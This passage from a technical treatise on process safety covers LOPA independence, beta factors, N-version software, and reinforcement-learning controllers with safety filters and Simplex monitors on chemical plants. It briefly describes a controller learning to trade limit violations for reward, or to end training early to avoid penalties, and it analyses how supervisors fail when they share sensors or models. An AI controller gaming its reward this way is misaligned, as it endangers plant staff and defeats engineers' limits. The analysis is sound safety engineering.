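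The gauge also failed 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 a year, which is 500 times the generic LOPA value of 0.1 a year for a control loop. Not all of these failures could have led to an overflow, since the gauge had to stick during a filling large enough to exceed the tank's capacity. But counting them would have shown that the switch was much more important than its designers could have expected.

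Investigators found no component that had disabled both the gauge and the switch, but the two shared a contractor and a management that did not follow up faults. The Competent Authority describes how this made the two layers depend on each other in practice. Staff relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch. Staff knew in April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but the site kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until July.

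This is a looser link than a common cause failure in the usual sense, because no single event disabled both layers, but it still violates the LOPA's assumption of independence. A site that tolerates a gauge sticking 14 times is more likely than average to have a neglected switch, so the average PFD is the wrong figure for that site.

Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The official investigation recommended that sites like Buncefield fit automatic overfill protection that is "physically and electrically separate and independent" of the tank gauging system, as quoted by UKOPA (2008), the British pipeline operators' association. This recommendation is sensible, but Tank 912 already had a separate switch, and more separation would not have fixed the switch's missing padlock.

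### Dependence that LOPA studies miss

After the explosion, fuel companies produced LOPA studies of their tanks. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, collected data from 15 of these studies and examined seven in detail for HSE. The studies were inconsistent in how they treated dependence between initiating events and protection layers. Some divided an initiating event into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare. Most did not test how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. The reviewers took the companies' information at face value and did not visit the sites, so they could not determine how much the true risks differed from the calculated ones.

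Human checks are especially easy to count twice. If an operator opens the wrong valve and tells a colleague which valve to check, the colleague will confirm that it is open and miss the error. The Process Safety Leadership Group also warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work. It advises giving no credit for a check unless the analyst can explain in writing why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed.

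Even factors outside the plant's control can depend on the accident. Many LOPAs include a probability that the escaped vapour ignites and a probability that someone is nearby. An overflow can raise both, because staff may respond by starting emergency equipment that ignites the vapour, as probably happened at Buncefield, and operators may enter the danger area to investigate.

A LOPA can also become out of date. According to the guidance part of IEC 61511, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, companies should periodically review whether components fail and demands occur more often than they assumed. If demands are more frequent, for instance after a company installs a learning controller, the trip may need a higher SIL.

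### Two channels and the beta factor

Adding a second complete channel can make the heater's low-flow trip more reliable, because either channel can then stop the fuel. If the two channels failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time t after a test would be (λt)². Averaging this over the test interval gives a PFD of (λT)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. That is somewhat higher than the square of the single channel's PFD, because engineers test both channels on the same day, so both are most likely to have failed just before the next test.

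To allow for shared causes, engineers use the beta factor (β), the share of a channel's dangerous failures that strike both channels. The pair then behaves like two independent channels with a slightly lower failure rate, plus a single imaginary channel that contains only the shared failures:

PFD = [(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2

With a beta of 10%, the first term is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, and about 95% of it comes from common-cause failures. The next table gives the result for other values of beta, with the same failure rate and a yearly test.

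| Beta | PFD of the two channels | Share from common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.000069 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.00024 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.00046 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.00089 | 98% |

At a beta of 10%, the second channel makes the trip about ten times more reliable, whereas independence would have made it about 170 times more reliable. A third channel with the same beta would lower the PFD only from 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing beta helps more, for example by using different types of flow sensor on separate pipe connections. Engineers can also test the channels six months apart instead of together, which halves the common cause term if they check the other channel whenever they find a fault in one.

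Beta applies to channels within one safety function. The 5% of flow loop failures that also disabled the trip is the equivalent fraction for two protection layers, but the ordinary LOPA formula has no term for it. An analyst has to add one or show that these shared failures are negligible.

### Where beta values come from

Common cause failures are so rare that few plants could measure their own beta, so most engineers estimate it from a checklist. IEC (2010) includes one method in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, and *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, in the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, describes a similar one. In one of its two scoring columns, programmable channels on separate circuit boards earn up to 85 points, those in separate racks 90, and those in separate rooms 95. Pairing a computer with a relay circuit earns up to 90 points for diversity, but pairing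 it with hard-wired electronics earns only up to 70. The items are reasonable, but the score is based on features that ought to prevent shared failures, not on how many occurred.

Field evidence suggests that many published betas are too low. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities and found higher values than many data sources give. Its report *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* also describes ways to adjust beta for a particular plant. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values with more operating experience. For the heater's two channels, a beta of 10% instead of 5% nearly doubles the PFD.

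The evidence is much weaker for software. IEC's Annex D covers only "hardware-related common cause failures". If both channels run the same program, beta for an error in that program is effectively 100%, however far apart the cabinets are. Using different programs should lower beta, but engineers have no checklist score for estimating the reduction.

### Programs written independently

In 1978, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and a majority vote of the programs decides the output. A related system on the Airbus A310 controls the wing's slats and flaps with two programs and disconnects if they disagree. If the programs failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure probabilities as they do for layers in a LOPA.

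*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and produced 241 results for each input. Before accepting a program, the researchers ran it on 200 random cases, using a different set for each program to avoid filtering out common errors. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

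Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is wrong when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the errors that others made.

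Two programs can fail together more often than their individual failure rates suggest, even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each program fails on 0.07% of inputs. If all inputs were equally hard, both programs would fail on about 5 in ten million. If instead all the failures fall within a difficult 1% of inputs, where each program has a 7% chance of failing, both fail on 0.01 × 0.07 × 0.07 of all inputs, or about 5 in 100,000. This is a hundred times as often, even though the two programs still fail independently on any given input.

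On average, a pair of the students' programs failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, equivalent to a beta of about 2%. But the pairs varied so much that this average is of little use. One Irvine program failed on 97 inputs, and a particular Virginia program also failed on 94 of them. Many other pairs never failed together. An engineer choosing two programs would not know in advance how often they would fail together.

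### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students objected that the experiment measured casual classroom work. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

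Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were published. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a statistical test of independence.

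One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a majority vote gives a wrong answer only if most programs make the same mistake. If they fail in different ways, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Joseph's point has some merit for a safety trip, since a disagreement can shut the heater down safely. But a trip's final decision is only whether to close the valves, so the voter detects no disagreement if two programs both wrongly leave them open.

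The stronger reply came from a repeat of the experiment by a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group had 20 programs written at four universities and also found that they did not fail independently. Its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that the success of redundancy in hardware, whose parts can wear out independently, does not simply carry over to software.

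All these experiments used students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Professional teams might make fewer shared errors, or more if they have learned the same habits. But the finding that independence cannot be assumed seems solid.

When the researchers combined the programs in threes, the average failure rate still fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.000001. A company can therefore reasonably use different programs as an extra precaution, but it should not multiply their failure probabilities to claim a higher SIL.

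Independence is hard to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that nobody can do it at the very low failure rates that aviation requires. A limit of one failure in a billion hours, for example, means one failure in more than 100,000 years of operation. The SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions common in process plants allow much higher failure rates, so realistic tests could provide more of the evidence if engineers know which demands to simulate.

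Cost was long the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people are again experimenting with writing many versions from one specification. If the same model writes all the versions, they may contain the same mistakes, so engineers would need to run them on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

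## Learning controllers in service and the limits placed around them

Learning controllers differ in how much of a plant they can change. An advisory model displays a recommendation, and an operator decides whether to follow it. A set-point model enters target values, and conventional control loops move the valves to reach them. A model with direct control sends position commands directly to the valves.

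On the fired heater, an advisory model might suggest lowering the outlet temperature by two degrees. A set-point model would enter the new temperature, and the ordinary fuel loop would reduce the flow. A direct controller would replace the fuel loop and move the valve.

The learning controller's role determines what can stop a wrong output. If it advises an operator, the operator can reject bad advice, but only after noticing that it is bad. If it sends set points to a conventional loop, the loop follows a bad set point just as it follows a good one, although engineers can restrict the range it accepts. If it controls a valve directly, a wrong output reaches the valve on the next control cycle unless a separate function blocks it.

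These roles describe only write access, whereas the usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469 depend on how the AI relates to a safety function. A company can determine a model's role by listing every value in the control system that the model is allowed to change.

### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

The direct controllers described below are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The state is the set of measurements the model receives, such as levels, temperatures and flows. The action is the output it sends back, such as two valve positions. The reward is a score for each step that engineers design to be high when the plant runs well. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and is the part that goes into service.

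Training usually takes place on a simulator, because the model has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. At each step the policy receives the simulated state and outputs an action, and the simulator calculates the next state and the reward. After many steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to favour actions that led to a high total:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

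Here r₀ is the immediate reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99 and one step a minute, a reward 90 minutes away counts for about 40% of an immediate one. Training can therefore favour actions whose benefits arrive late. This matters in a distillation column, where the product may respond slowly to a change in valve position.

When a controller is trained to maximise a total score, a gain in one part of the score can offset a violation in another. Suppose the controller earns one point for each minute that a column's level stays in the permitted band and loses one point for every 10 kg of steam used. A policy that saves 200 kg of steam by leaving the band for 15 minutes gains 20 points and loses 15, so training will favour it. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025),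 standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a policy respects limits, but process plants typically need it to do so at every step, in training as well as in service.

Engineers can add a large penalty for violating limits, but this does not guarantee that the controller will respect them, and it can have side effects. For example, a model can learn to end a training run early to avoid further penalties. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for every completed step to discourage this.

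### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning model directly controlled part of a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It belonged to a JSR business that is now ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, the control-system supplier that announced the trial, had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 (Yokogawa, 2022).

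Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, gives the most detailed account in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. Before the trial, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Attempts to automate the task with conventional controllers had failed.

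The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the model on it. Engineers then reviewed the model's behaviour. For the next six months, operators checked the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, the company let the model move the valves itself.

According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrained the model's output, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the model and return to conventional control.

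During the 35 days (840 hours), operators never had to take over, and all the product met its specification. Over the following year, the model handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control had. Manual control meant people moving valves by hand, so any working automation might have achieved some of that saving. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the model after it had run for almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023). Sakura now reports more than four years of service without a problem caused by the model.

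In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that operators phoned a manager several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the model, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it. The off switch depends on an operator judging when to use it, which is hard when good and bad moves both look unfamiliar.

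Four years without a problem is encouraging but weak statistical evidence. If an event has not happened in T years, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year, which here is 0.75 a year. To show that a learning controller has fewer than 0.1 dangerous failures a year, the generic LOPA value for a control loop, a company would need about 30 years without one, either from a single column or from several similar enough to combine their records. It would also have to restart the count after any retraining that substantially changed the model's behaviour. The Yokkaichi plant installed a new version in April 2022, shortly after the trial, and its staff were later working on another.

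### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

The same algorithm has since been used on a larger and more hazardous process. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated models were directly controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses an amine solution to remove carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas.

Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes how Yokogawa trained the models on a simulator and introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the unit. Yokogawa connected the models to the plant's existing control system to keep using that system's safety functions. It initially reported a 10–15% reduction in amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. The companies were still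 evaluating the models in detail. They did not report how long the models had run, how often the models had approached a limit or how often the trips had acted, all of which would be more useful to a safety engineer than the steam savings.

Evonik, a German chemical company, reported in November 2026 on an advisory system at its Oxeno business in Marl and Antwerp. Among other uses, it helps operators separate 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons. Engineers first simulated more than a million operating conditions with a physical model of the process, including some that rarely or never occur in plant records. They then trained AI models that reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. A dashboard shows the recommended operating point, and the operator makes the final decision. Evonik reports that steam use per tonne fell by about 6% in the first applications.

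Some of the clearest recent work on set points was done in simulation. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) used reinforcement learning to tune an operating recipe and the simple controllers that carry it out, on a model of an industrial polymerisation reactor. The method came close to the performance of an optimal controller, needed much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and produced a recipe that engineers can read.

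Suppliers have also begun to sell AI agents for control rooms. Honeywell (2026) introduced one, Experion Cognition, in June 2026 after a live demonstration at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. It is meant to detect abnormal situations early and help resolve them on the operator's behalf. According to Indian Chemical News, it runs on top of Honeywell's existing control system and can recommend corrective actions or, in some cases, carry them out.

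Honeywell reports that the product made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms in several pilots. Indian Chemical News (2026) also gives the companies' projections from trials in 2025, including up to 20% higher efficiency and 20% less downtime. Honeywell does not state whether the agents are language models, which values they can change or what limits apply to them.

ControlRooms, a Texas company, launched a system of four agents in September 2026. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes models that learn how thousands of process variables normally move together and flag departures from that pattern. The agents help staff find and fix problems, so their role is mainly advisory.

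An agent's permissions matter more than the type of model inside it. If a company gave an agent an operator's login, the agent could change set points, switch loops to manual and position valves directly. A narrower account would let it change only specified set points, within specified ranges.

### Fixed limits and the Simplex arrangement

A supervisor is a function, usually not learned, that limits or replaces the output of a learning controller. The simplest kind applies fixed limits. For example, it might keep a heater's fuel valve between 20% and 70% open and let it move by no more than 2% a minute. Such a rule is easy to check and works whatever the model outputs.

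The weakness of a fixed limit is that it stays the same in every situation. Consider a tank with a cross-section of 1 square metre, from which 0.3 cubic metres of liquid drain each minute. A learning controller sets the inflow, up to a maximum of 0.5 cubic metres a minute, and the level must stay below 2 metres. At the maximum inflow the level rises by 0.2 metres a minute, which is harmless when the tank is nearly empty and dangerous when it is nearly full. A fixed limit that is safe at every level would have to cap the inflow at 0.3 cubic metres a minute, so the controller could never raise the level.

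The Simplex arrangement takes the level into account. It has a learning controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor must switch to the simple controller early enough for it to keep the process within its limit. If the monitor checks the tank once a minute and the simple controller needs another minute to close the inlet valve, the level rises by 0.4 metres in the worst case before the flow stops, so the monitor must switch at 1.6 metres.

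This calculation assumes that the learning controller will always command the maximum inflow, so it doesn't require knowing how that controller works. It relies only on the physics of the tank, the speed of the valve, and the correctness of the monitor and the simple controller.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two monitors of this kind on simulated robots. One uses a learned estimate of whether the robot is safe. It greatly reduced violations but came with no guarantee. The other simulates what would happen if the fallback took over. With this monitor, a simulated car had no violations, because a stopped car is known to be safe. If a process has no such resting state, the fallback has to keep the process running, and engineers have much more to verify.

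*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for deciding whether a trained policy should go into service. The policy is simulated under disturbances such as sensor noise and delays, mainly in conditions near the edge of failure. A predictor then estimates how often the policy will fail, and the test adds a margin based on how far the predictor underestimated the risk of about 500 other policies. If the estimate with its margin is below 5%, the policy can go into service. If the estimate is above 5% even without the margin, the test rejects it. In between, a conventional controller runs the plant, though this fallback can also be worse than designers expect.

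The researchers tried this test on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a benchmark since 1993. Of the policies the test approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. When the real conditions differed by 30% from those assumed in the test, the figure rose to 19.4%.

On the same measure, conventional controllers did worse than the approved policies. The figure was 22.3% for PID, the standard formula in most control loops, and 11.2% for a robust form of model predictive control, which uses a process model to plan several moves ahead. The researchers' fallback was a version of that robust controller with tighter limits. A conventional controller is therefore not necessarily a safe fallback. Someone has to verify it for the states in which it will take over, which are likely to be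 the difficult ones.

None of these percentages can go into a LOPA, because they measure how often a bad policy passes a test, not how often a controller or protection layer fails.

### Safety filters and the barrier condition

The Simplex monitor replaces the learning controller completely. A safety filter instead checks each action the controller proposes, passes safe actions on unchanged, and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe action.

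Many filters define "safe" with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the process is within its limits. For the tank, h is the distance from the level to the limit, or 2 minus the level in metres. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition for a controller that acts in steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

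The number η, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the largest fraction of the remaining distance that the process may use up in one step. If h starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every step, h never becomes negative.

With one-minute steps and η at 0.2, the level in the tank may rise by at most 20% of the remaining distance to its limit each minute. At a level of 1.5 metres, h is 0.5, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 metres. Since 0.3 cubic metres drain away each minute, the filter allows an inflow of up to 0.4 cubic metres. If the learning controller sets the inflow at 0.35, the filter leaves it unchanged, but it reduces a setting of 0.5 to 0.4.

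| Level (m) | h (m) | Largest rise in the next minute (m) | Largest inflow (m³/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Below 1 metre the filter does not restrict the controller, but near the limit the filter slows the filling until inflow equals outflow. A larger η would let the level approach the limit faster. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues regard this adjustability as an advantage over an older family of filters, which typically intervene only at the boundary (*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, 2025).

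The calculation needs a model of the process, which here is the outflow of 0.3 metres a minute. If deposits have partly blocked the outlet and only 0.2 drains away, the filter still allows an inflow of 0.3 at the 2-metre limit, and the level keeps rising by 0.1 metres a minute. Engineers can add a margin for such errors. A margin of 0.1 metres a minute would keep the level below 2 metres even with the blockage, but when the outlet is clear, the controller could no longer raise the level above 1.5 metres.

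This margin is hard to choose from data. Kushwaha and Biron used data from one policy to set margins that should have covered the model's error on 95% of steps. When they applied the same margins to policies produced by reinforcement learning, coverage fell to as little as 3% in simulated drone flights. The original policy had varied its actions too little for the model to learn what other actions would do. Data with more varied actions restored coverage to between 88% and 96%.

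Routine plant records are likely to have the same problem, because operators and conventional loops avoid unusual valve positions. A company could collect better data by deliberately varying the valve positions, but production staff may object, and it would be dangerous near the limits.

The drone experiments also show that a filter can help when engineers add it to a finished policy. Kushwaha and Biron tested 120 policies on new simulated flights, and 114 met the safety criterion with the filter, compared with 78 without it. But a filter enforces only the limits written into it, so a filter for the tank's level does not limit its temperature.

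He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, avoid the need for a process model by learning directly which actions are safe in which states. They can prove that the resulting filter is safe if the learning error stays within a known bound and an expert controller is available to learn from. They have no formal guarantee when they train the filter by reinforcement learning without such an expert. A learned filter also gives engineers a second trained model to verify.

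### A test on connected tanks

Yin and colleagues tested filters on the quadruple tank, a laboratory benchmark in which two inputs control the levels in four connected tanks. Their filters are predictive and do not use a barrier function. At each step, the filter plans several moves that keep the process within its limits, of which the first is as close as possible to the proposed action. It carries out that first move and then plans again.

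The researchers added random errors of increasing size to a conventional controller, so the experiment shows how filters handle bad commands in general rather than those of a trained policy. They compared a filter that used a written process model with one whose constraints they had trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested both filters on a standard control problem in which a cart has to balance a pole. The table gives the share of steps that broke a safety limit across 100 simulated runs.

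| Task and size of the added error | No filter | Filter with a written model | Trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tanks, 0.2 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Four tanks, 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Four tanks, 5 | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart following a path, 5 | 23% | 68% | 0% |
| Cart following a path, 8 | 97% | No solution | 0% |

On the tanks, both filters removed every violation in 100 runs. That result is still compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%, by the same 3/T reasoning as for Yokkaichi.

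The cart results are less reassuring, because the filter with a written model nearly tripled the violations at an error of 5. The researchers blame the filter's short planning horizon, which let the cart drift into states from which it could not recover. The filter's model may also have contributed, because it treated the cart's motion as linear when the simulated motion was nonlinear. With an error of 8, the filter could not find any action that satisfied its constraints. A designer has to decide in advance what the system does in that case, such as closing the inlet valve.

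The trained filter did well throughout, and the researchers offer a mathematical test that can prove it safe for every possible command. But the test assumes linear behaviour and requires a process model, even though the filter runs without one. For a real plant, the proof's reliability would depend on the accuracy of that model.

### Why a supervisor is not a safety instrumented system

A supervisor can compensate for bad outputs from a learned model, but it usually depends on the same sensors, valves and control computer as the learning controller. An SIS also has to work when one of these has failed.

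Suppose the tank's level gauge sticks at 1.5 metres. The Simplex monitor hands over only when the reading reaches 1.6, so it never does. The barrier filter calculates the same safe inflow of 0.4 every minute, and if the controller keeps requesting more than that, the real level passes 2 metres after five minutes, even though both supervisors are working as designed.

A jammed control valve defeats the supervisor as it would defeat a trip that shared the valve. If the supervisor runs on the same computer as the model, a crash can stop both and leave the valve in its last position. A shared process model is harder to notice. Engineers may train the policy on a simulator and then build the filter from the same equations. An error in the outflow term then makes the policy fill the tank too fast and the filter allow it.

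A supervisor in the BPCS can count as a protection layer if it is independent enough, but only for a risk reduction of up to 10, the usual limit for a BPCS layer. The Yokkaichi plant kept its interlocks and its rule-based limits. Its staff told Yokogawa that they were not worried about the AI, partly because the plant had safety instrumentation.

The tank's supervisor would need its own level sensor, logic solver and shut-off valve to become a safety instrumented function. The company would have to take a SIL from the LOPA, specify, design, test and maintain the function to that SIL, and control changes to it as it would for any other SIF. Neither the learning controller nor the computer that loads its new versions could have permission to alter the function.

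A barrier filter could in principle meet these requirements, but the SIS would need a reliable measurement of the outflow as well as the level, and engineers would have to validate the filter's process model. The calculation would also have to finish within a fixed time on every cycle. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation for systems that need faster answers, but their formal guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

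Most designers would probably leave out the calculation and compare the level with a fixed limit. The result is an ordinary trip, which stops the inflow completely, whereas the filter would only have reduced it. Since a trip interrupts production, a company has good reason to keep the filter in the BPCS and put the trip in the SIS.

The trip must handle the worst command the learning controller can send, even if the filter fails. If the tank overflows at 2.5 metres and the trip acts at 2.2, the liquid can rise only 0.3 metres more before it overflows. With the inlet fully open and the outlet completely blocked, that takes 36 seconds, so the sensor, logic solver and shut-off valve together must stop the flow in less time.

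## How a learning controller affects a safety system it does not control

Suppose the heater's low-flow trip has its own sensor, logic solver and shut-off valves, and nothing a learning controller does can disable them. The accident frequency in the layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is still correct only if the plant runs as the trip's designers assumed, with a certain number of upsets a year, a certain range of operating conditions, and operators who respond to alarms. A learning controller can change all three while every part of the trip works perfectly.

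Both conventional and learning controllers can invalidate assumptions that a safety system relies on. Engineers are less likely to notice this in advance with a learning controller, because it can change many operating conditions at once and they have no complete description of what it will do.

### More demands on the same trip

A plant is often most profitable very close to one of its limits, so optimisers tend to run it there. Oil & Gas Journal's *Advanced process control cuts offshore production constraints* reports that advanced process control lets offshore platforms run at or near their limits, and that BP's first use of it on a European platform raised production by 2%. PTQ (2022), a refining magazine, describes a neural-network controller that runs a catalytic cracker up to limits such as regenerator temperature and gas compressor capacity.

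Operating limits normally lie some way inside the trip settings, so a plant can run at a limit without tripping, but with less room for an upset. Suppose the heater's trip acts when the flow through the tubes falls below 60 tonnes an hour. Under conventional control the flow averages 80 and varies by about 5 either way. A learning controller cuts the variation to 2, so the company lets it save pumping power by lowering the average to 68. The gap to the trip is still four times the ordinary variation, but it has shrunk from 20 tonnes an hour to 8. If the pump partly loses suction and the flow drops by 15 tonnes an hour, it now falls to 53 instead of 65, and the trip has to act.

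If the pump does this 0.7 times a year, the demand rate rises from 0.1 to 0.8 a year. The earlier LOPA then gives:

0.8 × 0.0044 × 0.01 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ bursts a year, or one in about 29,000 years

This is eight times the original frequency, although the SIS has not changed. The calculation assumes that the new upsets are as dangerous as the old one and that the relief valve is as effective against them. Milder upsets would add less. To cancel the increase, the company would have to reduce the trip's PFD to 0.00055, which is in the SIL 3 band, or test the trip every six or seven weeks instead of once a year.

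A learning controller can place extra demands on a safety trip by driving the process to the trip point more often, and separate hardware cannot prevent this. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives a changed demand rate as its example of how AI can affect a safety function indirectly.

A better remedy is to prevent the controller from operating the process within a minimum distance of the trip setting. Engineers should base that distance on the upsets they expect the process to absorb, since ordinary variation is a poor guide to them. They also need to enforce it outside the model. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, the usual constrained forms of reinforcement learning mainly aim to respect limits on average. However, even a single crossing of the trip setting places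 a demand on the safety system.

### More than one demand a year

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD estimates the accident rate correctly only while demands are rare. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives the example of a trip that fails dangerously once in 25 years and that engineers test every year, so its PFD is 0.02. At 100 demands a year, the multiplication predicts two accidents a year, yet the trip fails only 0.04 times a year. The multiplication counts several accidents for each failure, when in practice the first accident would reveal the failure.

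For a trip with a single channel, King uses this formula instead:

H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

H is the frequency of demands on which the trip fails, D is the demand rate, and λ and T are the failure rate and test interval, as before. When D is small, the formula reduces to D × λT/2, the ordinary LOPA product. When D is large, H levels off at λ. The table shows the results of both methods for the heater's trip, which has a λ of 0.00876 a year.

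| Demands a year | Unanswered demands a year, by multiplication | Unanswered demands a year, by King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00043 |
| 0.8 | 0.0035 | 0.0029 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0087 |
| 22 | 0.096 | 0.0088 |

By this formula, increasing the demand rate from 0.1 to 0.8 a year multiplies the accident frequency by a little under seven. Even a very high demand rate could raise it only about twentyfold, unless frequent use wears out the trip.

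IEC 61511 places the function in high-demand mode when demands exceed one a year. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, point out that the standard then allows engineers to use either the PFD or the hourly frequency of dangerous failures, without advising them which to choose. The heater's trip is in the SIL 2 band by PFD, but only in the SIL 1 band by frequency, at one dangerous failure per million hours. A SIL 2 function in high-demand mode must also keep working after one device has failed, so a single channel is no longer enough.

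If engineers keep using the PFD, they have to test more often as demands become more frequent. In the white paper's example, a trip on a flare drum needs about 4 tests a year at 2 demands a year, and 36 tests a year at 20 demands. Lundteigen and colleagues call such frequent testing unrealistic and warn that it would wear out the devices. They suggest counting successful responses to demands as tests, and *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* provides formulas for doing so. This method needs good records because a successful trip does not prove that every device worked. For example, the heater's flame goes out if either of two shut-off valves in series closes, even if the other valve fails.

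Companies can operate a safety function in high-demand mode without knowing it. King describes a project team that assumed a flare-drum trip would act less than once a year, until people who had run similar plants estimated 22 demands a year. King also collected five sets of safety functions from specialists, and 8 of the 273 functions were in high-demand mode.

### Whether better control lowers the demand rate

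One objection is that a good controller corrects upsets before they reach the trip, and some simulations support this. In *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, Garcia (2021) used predictive control with an explicit measure of safety to keep the relief valve on a simulated pressurised drum from opening.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the most detailed test, on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. Alhazmi compared basic control loops alone with the full conventional scheme, which adds loops that correct the feed composition and cut production near the pressure limit. Over 39 two-day episodes, the plant tripped 15 times under the basic loops and never under the full scheme. Alhazmi chose some of the disturbances because they separate the two schemes, so these counts are not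 demand rates. But the difference persisted in a more varied set of 192 episodes, with 57 trips under the basic loops and 3 under the full scheme.

Alhazmi also put language models above the basic loops. Every few hours, or when an alarm sounded, a model could change set points, switch on the extra loops or start a prepared procedure. Four model configurations had 3 trips in 156 episodes, far fewer than with the basic loops alone.

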